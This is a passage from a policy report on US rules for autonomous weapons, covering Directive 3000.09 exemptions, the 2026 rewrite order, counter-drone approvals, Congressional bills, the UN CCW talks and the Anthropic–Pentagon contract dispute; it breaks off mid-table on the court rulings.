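- Operator-supervised systems that select and engage materiel targets for local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. They may defend fixed installations that have personnel, including over a network from somewhere else. They may also defend platforms with people on board, such as ships and vehicles, from the platform itself or over a network.
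- Operator-supervised systems that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in accordance with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons.

Materiel means equipment rather than people. In the usual military sense it includes aircraft and boats, so an exempt weapon may still fire at one with a crew aboard. A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that the defence cannot keep up. Non-kinetic force works without a projectile or an explosion, for example by jamming a drone's radio link.

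The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for bases and crewed ships, because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or large enough to overwhelm defences. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons does not require an operator who can intervene.

The directive leaves out cyber capabilities entirely, however autonomous they are. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, vehicles and other platforms that carry no weapons, and any system that is not a weapon. Bombs and missiles fall outside it too if they have no guidance or if an operator steers them by hand, for instance by laser or wire. A missile defence system that is exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's rules on human judgement, testing, training and legal review. The directive sets no such requirements for cyber capabilities, though other Pentagon rules and the law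 still apply.

### Three systems in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The result depends on whether the directive covers the system, whether the system has an autonomous mode, whether an exemption applies, and whether an earlier approval already covers it. The table applies these criteria to three systems that nobody has reviewed before: a ship's gun like Phalanx that a crew monitors, a base's anti-drone gun that no operator can stop, and a military cyber defence agent.

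| | Supervised ship's gun | Unsupervised counter-drone gun | Cyber defence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the directive apply? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it select and engage targets by itself? | Yes | Yes | Not relevant |
| Can an operator end an engagement? | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, defence of a crewed ship | No | Not relevant |
| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes, before development and before fielding | No |
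| Does the directive require testing and a legal review? | Yes | Yes | No |

The ship's gun is exempt only while the Navy uses it as the exemption describes. Setting the gun to fire automatically at swimmers would require senior review, because people are not materiel. Automatic fire at a fast attack boat would probably remain exempt, even though the boat has a crew. Moving the gun to an uncrewed vessel would not require senior review either, provided that a remote operator could stop the gun.

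Whether the counter-drone gun needs senior review depends heavily on small changes in its design. If the Army gives it an operator with a working stop button, the gun becomes exempt when defending a staffed base against a time-critical attack. The same supervised gun guarding an unstaffed fuel depot would need the review, because the exemption covers only installations with personnel. If the Army replaces the gun with a jammer that harms nobody, the jammer is exempt even with no operator. A stop button is cheap to add, and a programme manager who wants to avoid months of review has a strong incentive to add one, whether or not the operator will have time to press it.

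The cyber defence agent falls outside the directive at the flowchart's first question, whether it isolates one laptop or enters another country's network to disable a server, as Haataja's hypothetical system Chaos does. An agent like Chaos could cause more damage than a ship's gun, across a wider area and with less warning. Yet the directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require such an agent to allow human judgement or let people turn it off.

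### The case for the exemptions, and against

The directive does not explain its exemptions, but their wording suggests a rationale. They mostly cover weapons that defend nearby people or vehicles, target equipment, must respond faster than a person can, and can be stopped by an operator. The military had used such weapons for decades before 2012. A ship's gun that fires only at approaching missiles can also harm fewer bystanders than a weapon that searches for targets. Requiring three senior Pentagon officials to approve every upgrade twice would delay protection and leave them less time for weapons that raise harder questions.

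That argument works well for a gun firing at sea-skimming missiles in open water, but less well for a long-range defence in crowded airspace. A Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode would fit today's exemption for installations, although Hawley's study suggests that Patriot crews' power to intervene was worth little without better training. The words "networked defense" broaden the category further, since the launcher may be far from both the base it protects and the person supervising it.

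The senior review might not have prevented the 2003 shootings, because the three officials can miss the same problems as the testers or approve a weapon despite the problems the testers found. But before fielding, they would have had to verify that crews understood Patriot's limitations, whereas the service checks its own training for an exempt weapon. A narrower exemption could cover only ballistic missile defence and require senior review for any other class of target that the weapon may engage automatically. The officials would then have examined the broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles that led to the Tornado's destruction.

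A further difficulty is that the Pentagon applies the exemptions itself. The directive calls for the Pentagon's purchasing rules to require a written finding that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A working group from several Pentagon offices can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks. Commanders need approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption. None of these checks involves anyone outside the Pentagon, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its findings.

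Public information suggests that the senior review was rare for years. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In August 2023 a senior official said that the department had started using the process, but that the details were classified. The 2019 statement could mean that the Pentagon was building no weapons of the kind the review covers, or that the exemptions covered everything it built. Outsiders cannot tell which. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

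The directive covers accountability after a mistake in the least detail. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and they remain responsible for how they use AI. The directive sets no penalty for breaching it, gives victims no remedy and does not require an investigation when a weapon hits something it should not have. It does require that the relevant staff can audit the technology, and that data be collected after operational testing as the chief tester directs. Neither requirement quite amounts to a duty to keep a working record of every engagement, which Riggs found missing in the battalion that shot down White.

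### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies, and its terms for suppliers bear on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

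The memorandum does not abolish the senior review or specify a replacement for any part of it. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Pentagon could satisfy the memorandum by making modest changes, such as new definitions and faster paperwork, or by exempting many more weapons from senior review.

The effect of a revised directive would depend largely on how the Pentagon carries over the memorandum's definition of controllability, which is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. The current directive's definition of an operator-supervised system is stricter, because the operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Under the memorandum's definition, a team could claim that a system is controllable if they read the logs the next morning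 and correct the software. If the revised directive used that definition for supervision, the exemptions for bases and ships would no longer guarantee that an operator has a chance to stop the weapon.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This continues the existing directive's approach. A chain of command can act quickly and discipline its members, but when it investigated itself in 2003, it punished nobody.

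A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a hurried revision. He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in allied countries, which might then close their bases and airspace to American forces. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. His questions included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. He requested answers by 26 June.

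Gallego's argument is persuasive because it does not depend on valuing restraint over military strength. The Tornado was an ally's aircraft, and its destruction shows that a defensive weapon can cause the harm he describes without enemy interference. But his letter does not show that the revision would weaken the safeguards, since the Pentagon had not published a draft.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December, no sign of an updated directive had emerged, and the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without announcing it.

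Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, arguing that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or missile that does the damage.

The directive already covers such software when it is part of a weapon, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, which might include software that only recommends targets to a headquarters. Air defences increasingly work over networks, so the program that labels an aircraft hostile may be far from the launcher, and several kinds of weapon may rely on it. The CSIS proposal would subject these classifiers to the same scrutiny as weapons. It would need to define them carefully so that the Pentagon did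 not have to treat every radar display as a weapon.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While the revision was pending, Hegseth issued a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the Pentagon's approval of equipment for detecting and stopping drones. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth told officials to treat any delay in approving such equipment as an operational risk. The case for haste is serious because unauthorised drones have flown over American bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and a base that waits months for permission to use a jammer goes without that defence in the meantime.

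The details come from *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a news summary of the Pentagon's release. Lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data, and may grant temporary or conditional approval where testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office.

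An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, has officials record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and it drops a line that gave a deputy general counsel a part in coordinating a fielding review.

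Neither version removes the legal or safety reviews, and according to the Pentagon's release, the memo does not change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone systems. Avoiding duplicate tests is sensible, but the memo speeds up the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which are the main independent checks on most counter-drone systems before fielding. Most of these systems already do not need senior review, because an operator can intervene or because they only jam.

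The memo also makes it easier to approve a system than to refuse it. An official who blocks an unsafe gun must justify the decision to a task force charged with getting counter-drone systems into use. Published accounts mention no similar requirement for an official who approves one too quickly, and the mistake may not be discovered until the gun fires on a light aircraft. A fairer rule would require a written account of the risk in both cases.

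### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also plans to reorganise the people who buy and use these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

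Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the Army, Navy and Air Force do when they develop and buy weapons. The directive mostly separates those jobs from fighting. The services build the weapons, test them and submit them for senior review, while combatant commanders must use them within their approved limits. A command that did both would judge for itself whether the weapons it bought met its operational needs.

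Special Operations Command is a precedent. It both buys and uses equipment, and the directive names it among the bodies that must test weapons and submit them for review. The directive does not name the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its general rules would still cover the command, as they cover every part of the Pentagon, but a revised directive should explicitly assign it the testing duties. It would also help if testers outside the command made the final decision on whether a weapon was ready.

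Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. Under the November memo, officials must discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, but if no legislation follows, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Parts of the new structure could therefore begin work before Congress has decided who should oversee it.

### What Congress has proposed

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, S. 4682, would put duties of supervision, termination, fail-safes and record-keeping into law. The directive already covers some of this ground, as the comparison shows:

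| Kelly's subject | What the directive already requires |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Design that allows appropriate human judgement, but no general duty to have an operator watching |
| Termination | Clear procedures for switching off, and an end to any engagement that exceeds its limits unless an operator gives further input |
| Fail-safes | Design and testing that reduce the likelihood and consequences of failure to acceptable levels |
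| Records | Auditable technology, and data collection as the chief tester directs |

A statute could add most by requiring supervision and records. A general duty of supervision would cover the unsupervised counter-drone gun, which the directive permits after senior review. A duty to keep records would help investigators whatever the weapon's classification, with almost no loss of speed. Putting all four duties in a statute would also make them harder to remove, because a deputy secretary cannot waive a statute unless Congress allows it.

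The House's text for the 2027 defence act concerned mission planning, an earlier stage of control. The directive already directs commanders to include autonomous weapons in their mission planning "as appropriate". If a weapon will act too fast for anyone to intervene, planning is the right time to set its targets, area and hours of operation. But an investigator cannot learn from even a good plan what the weapon did, so planning complements Kelly's duties without replacing them.

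The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December 2026, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The act includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous, kinetic defences against small drones. These defences are similar to the counter-drone gun in the flowchart. The standards could matter a good deal if they cover not only performance but also misidentification and the operator's ability to stop an engagement.

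The act was not yet law on 9 December, when *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) still described it as a bill. Whether or not its final text also includes Kelly's duties or the House's language on planning, none of these provisions binds the Pentagon until Congress passes the act and the president signs it.

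## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive and the bills in Congress govern only American forces. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already restricts how every side in an armed conflict may use autonomous weapons. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need additional rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

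### What the law already requires

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines any violent act against an enemy as an attack, even if it is purely defensive. Firing a ship's gun at an enemy missile is therefore legally an attack, and the people who use the gun have the same duties as a bomber crew.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank or a missile meets that test by its nature. A bus meets it only while carrying troops. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything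 feasible to verify the target, and to choose methods that spare civilians.

These rules protect civilians and any enemy soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. They do not cover an army's missiles hitting its own side, so shootings like those of 2003 would not normally count as violations.

### A weapon activated hours before it fires

A soldier with a rifle applies the law of war to a target in view, but when a commander switches on an automatic counter-drone gun at dusk, nobody knows what it will fire at, or exactly where. If the gun first fires at three in the morning, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, treats the strike as an attack that began at dusk, because that was the last point at which a person could judge it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the commander must be satisfied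 in advance that every strike the gun might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, and must allow for foreseeable changes before it fires.

To comply with the rule of distinction, a commander who leaves the gun running overnight has to choose targets whose legal status will not change before morning. A missile will still be a military objective hours later, but a truck that carried soldiers at dusk may be carrying refugees by three in the morning. To judge proportionality, the commander has to estimate who will be near the target or under the debris throughout the night. As a precaution, the commander also needs to know how the gun's sensors perform in the dark and in bad weather, and how an enemy might deceive them.

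A rough calculation shows why time and area matter so much. If $\lambda$ civilian aircraft an hour pass within the gun's range, the gun stays on for $T$ hours, and it mistakes each aircraft for a drone with probability $f$, the expected number of mistaken engagements is

$$N = \lambda T f$$

If four aircraft an hour pass within range, the gun is on for ten hours a night and the error rate is one in 1,000, the expected number of mistakes is 0.04 a night, or about one every 25 nights. Switching the gun on for only two hours a night reduces this to one every 125 nights. A shorter range also helps, because fewer aircraft pass through it. The commander can control the time and the area, but the error rate depends on the software and the surroundings, and only realistic testing can establish it.

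In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disputes the ICRC's view. He breaks the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. A commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but only the weapon, after activation, can establish that the object its sensors have found is a launcher. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air defences, and dives on a match. He argues that if people had to complete every legal assessment before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

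The Tornado shooting fits this analysis. An anti-radiation missile is plainly a lawful target, so the programmers made no legal error when they put that class of weapon on Patriot's list of threats. The failure came later, when the software matched a descending aircraft to the list. If the aircraft had been an airliner, the legality of the shot would have depended on whether the crew and their commanders had done everything feasible to check that match.

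Sari sees three ways to deal with duties that arise after activation. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person, which takes time. It could make the remaining judgements itself, but current systems cannot assess proportionality well enough. Or it could hold fire whenever civilians or their property might be at risk. A Harpy that holds fire misses one chance to strike, but a ship's crew may die if its defences hold fire. The ICRC's strict advance limits on targets, time and area therefore remain the more practical safeguard for fast defences, even if Sari is right that the machine must finish the verification.

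### Weapons reviews

Before a new weapon, means or method of warfare reaches any commander, Article 36 of the protocol requires the state studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

An autonomous weapon contains a description of its targets, so its reviewers must judge part of the targeting, for all the conditions in which the state expects to use the weapon. Reviewers of an ordinary artillery shell can leave the choice of target to whoever fires it. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful from the outset if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it amounts to firing blind. It thinks the same is probably true of weapons whose behaviour can change through machine learning after an attack begins.

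More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have identified only about twenty states with a formal review procedure. One of the twenty is the United States, which has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. States seldom publish the results. A review describes what a weapon can do and where it fails, which would help an enemy, and it may contain the manufacturer's trade secrets. Article 36 does not require publication or empower any outside body to check the reviews. Outsiders therefore rarely learn whether a review led a state to change or reject a weapon.

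### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), open to every party. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature, in a decision reproduced in United Nations (2025). The group met formally for 30 days on this between 2024 and 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

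The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty they reject would not restrain the weapons they build. Under this rule, the CCW parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely. For anti-personnel landmines, the parties agreed only to tighten the restrictions, so states that wanted a full ban negotiated one outside the convention in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face a similar choice between a weak text with the major powers and a strong one without them.

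### What the negotiating text would ban and control

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's working draft of December 2025, describes autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It separates prohibited weapons from those that states may use under controls.

The first group consists of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. The draft also forbids using any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Existing law already forbids nearly all of this, so a state that considers its own weapons lawful gives up very little by agreeing. The draft does not include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants because software cannot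 reliably tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is about to shoot.

For all other autonomous weapons, the draft lists five measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control suited to the context. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, listed the measures then in the draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identified one that had already been removed.

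| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | The final report drops the reference to ethics |
| Scale | Limits such as those on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without a human, including through real-time learning | Still in the draft on 1 September, as a rule that only a human may change targets and mission |
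| Stopping | Timely deactivation, and/or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | Deactivation or neutralisation still in the draft on 1 September |
| Place and targets | A defined perimeter, and military objects only | The restriction to objects that are military by nature was gone by August |

The limits on scale closely resemble the Pentagon's rule on time and area. The words "and/or" weaken the stopping provision, because a gun that switches itself off at a set time would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. In its own proposal, the ICRC also asks for effective human supervision and timely intervention.

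The December draft goes further than the Pentagon's directive on what happens after a mistake. It would require states to maintain internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. That would cover a missile fired at an airliner, but probably not one fired at an ally's jet. The draft also rules out shifting responsibility to a machine, but leaves existing law to determine which commander or state is responsible.

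The text shrank further in the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September. In den Bosch removed a paragraph of the December draft under which states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of 3 September, records his reasons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had.

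Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states then insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report omits references to design and development and no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Both cuts weaken control over fast defences in particular. The criteria that led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado were a design decision, and the crew had a minute to correct the result once they saw it. Sari had also treated the four deleted qualities as the threshold for deciding which checks people may hand to a machine, so removing them leaves weapons reviewers with fewer criteria to test against.

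### How the proposals treat defensive systems

The adopted text has no exemption for defence. Just before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record that its definition depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, he added that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. Phalanx therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even though the Navy bought it to stop missiles. The December draft also covers weapons that damage only objects, although it allows certain types of system to be excluded later.

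A definition based on purpose would have been easy to exploit, since a state could call almost any weapon defensive. A gun built to hit missiles can also fire at a crowded boat. But meeting the draft's definition does not make a weapon illegal. The draft would not ban a supervised ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open water, and the gun's crew already sets most of the limits the draft recommends.

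The United States defended such systems in a 2024 submission to the UN. It said its definition of autonomous weapons was meant to cover Phalanx and Aegis, the main air-defence system on American cruisers and destroyers, and that forces had employed both "for decades without controversy". That record is a good argument against banning every weapon that selects its own targets, but it is less relevant to new weapons that roam over a wide area or hunt for people. The record is also worse than the submission implies, because the cruiser that shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 carried Aegis, although people made the decision to fire.

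The ICRC bases its proposed limits on current military practice. Militaries now use most autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC wants a treaty to make these practices compulsory. Under such a treaty, Phalanx could still defend a ship on the open sea. A Patriot battery in automatic mode beneath a busy civilian air route would have difficulty complying, and an unsupervised counter-drone gun would not comply.

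A shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a military objective by use, not by nature, so a strict reading of the ICRC's target rule would forbid automatic fire at one of the most common threats a base now faces. Negotiators could solve this by allowing automatic fire at any uncrewed aircraft that enters a closed zone around a base, relying on the limit on area, rather than on target type, to protect bystanders.

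States also disagree about when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in den Bosch asked them in 2025 whether people could do so indirectly, before a system selects a target. Turkey said in the session of 4 September that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. It thinks a weapon may act within limits that a person has already authorised, including to protect itself. This is the only workable reading for a ship with seconds to respond, but it would permit much more if applied to a drone that searches a city for hours.

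The last gap is peacetime use. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report narrows the text's scope from international law in general to the law of war, which applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, the text would not cover an automatic gun guarding a base in the United States against unidentified drones. The main international restraint on such a gun would be human rights law, which allows lethal force only as a last resort. Campaigners wanted the text to refer to human rights law.

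### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group sent its report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the expert group's text. By early September the number had risen to 70, or 55% of the convention's 128 parties, which would have been enough to open negotiations under majority voting.

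Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations on a binding protocol. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's reasons, given at a preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted legal clarity before differing national interpretations undermined the law, and argued that another round of discussion would not settle the points the experts had left open.

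Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. At the September meeting, Russia had said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose its own methods. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of some precise weapons, which is a reason to set standards that separate them from the rest.

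The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Jurist, a legal news service, says the country prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes both powers' stance to a wish for more freedom to develop the weapons. Optional guidelines would be quicker to revise than a treaty as technology changes, but they would add little to the Pentagon's existing rules, which it can rewrite or waive.

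In September, China welcomed the experts' report, supported the continuous development of rules for new technologies, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether the rules should be binding.

European governments were divided. France called for a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were among the states that resisted binding rules. Britain had argued in September for a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus the experts had reached. In the final hours, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Brazil softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

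On 21 November, negotiators announced that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war during 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. After drafting the text, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. That view has some basis, since the new mandate is for an instrument, whereas the previous one was only for elements of one. Campaigners called the new mandate watered down and said it postpones a ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Their concern about time is well founded, because a CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and binds only states that accept it. Even if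 the group succeeds in 2028, binding rules could hardly apply before 2029, and Russia and the United States could stay out.

### Why cyber operations fall outside the talks

The convention deals with conventional weapons, and the expert group's definition requires a weapon combined with technology that selects and engages a target. Software that blocks traffic or isolates a laptop does not fit that definition. Software that destroys a turbine might, because the December draft includes systems that only damage objects. However, the delegates wrote their controls for guns, missiles and drones. Delegates at other UN meetings discuss conduct in cyberspace but have paid little attention to autonomy. Most hostile cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where the law of war does not apply and states argue about sovereignty and countermeasures.

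Weapons review covers more than the talks do, because Article 36 applies to any new "means or method of warfare" as well as to weapons. A military agent designed to disable an enemy's air-defence computers during a war would probably need a review, especially if its effects could injure people or destroy equipment. An agent that only cleans the military's own computers would not, because it uses no force against an adversary. States disagree about whether deleting an enemy's data without causing physical damage counts as an attack, so it is disputed whether an agent that does this needs a review.

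Even when a review is required, software is harder to review than a gun. Reviewers can fire a gun on a test range, but a cyber agent's effects depend on the network it enters, which reviewers may never have seen. An agent that strikes back at an attacking server may disrupt a hospital that relies on the same server. Developers may also update an agent every week, and Article 36 does not specify how large a change requires a new review. The December draft would require one after any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies and engages targets, but only for weapons within the draft's definition. Article 36 binds only states, so it does not require companies and hospitals to review the defensive agents they run.

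## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Article 36 gives a private supplier no part in reviewing a weapon that uses its software, but the supplier can still try to limit that use by contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, did this when it supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon. In 2026 it refused to drop its last two limits, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. One federal court has struck down the label under one statute, but another court has upheld it under a different statute.

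### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

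Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, block a prohibited use, or alter or shut down a model that was already running on the Pentagon's systems. A Claude model does not change after delivery, so Anthropic has to train a replacement to correct one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement, and the Pentagon then decides whether to install it.

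In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. A better model could remove the first objection, which is about engineering, but it would widen the gap in the law behind the second.

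In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

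Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

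### Missile defence and the phone call

A ban on autonomous warfare is hardest to justify for missile defence. The court's statement of facts records a disagreement that applies directly to missile defence, although the statement does not mention it. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to depart from one of its red lines. He had earlier described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

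The court treated the same conversation as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

The two accounts are compatible. Permission by telephone is a real concession for an operation that takes a week to plan, but it is useless to a ship's crew with 27 seconds to decide. If Anthropic's ban covered automatic interception, which is unclear, Michael's objection was strong. "Lethal autonomous warfare" most naturally describes weapons that choose people to kill, whereas an interceptor is meant to destroy a missile. But Patriot interceptors killed three airmen in 2003 when crews thought they were firing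 at missiles. A sentence permitting automatic fire at missiles and uncrewed drones, within limits the Pentagon had set and tested, would have answered the military's best argument and left the rest of the ban in place.

### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges to the designations go to different courts. A federal district court in California heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which deals with national security systems. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

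| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
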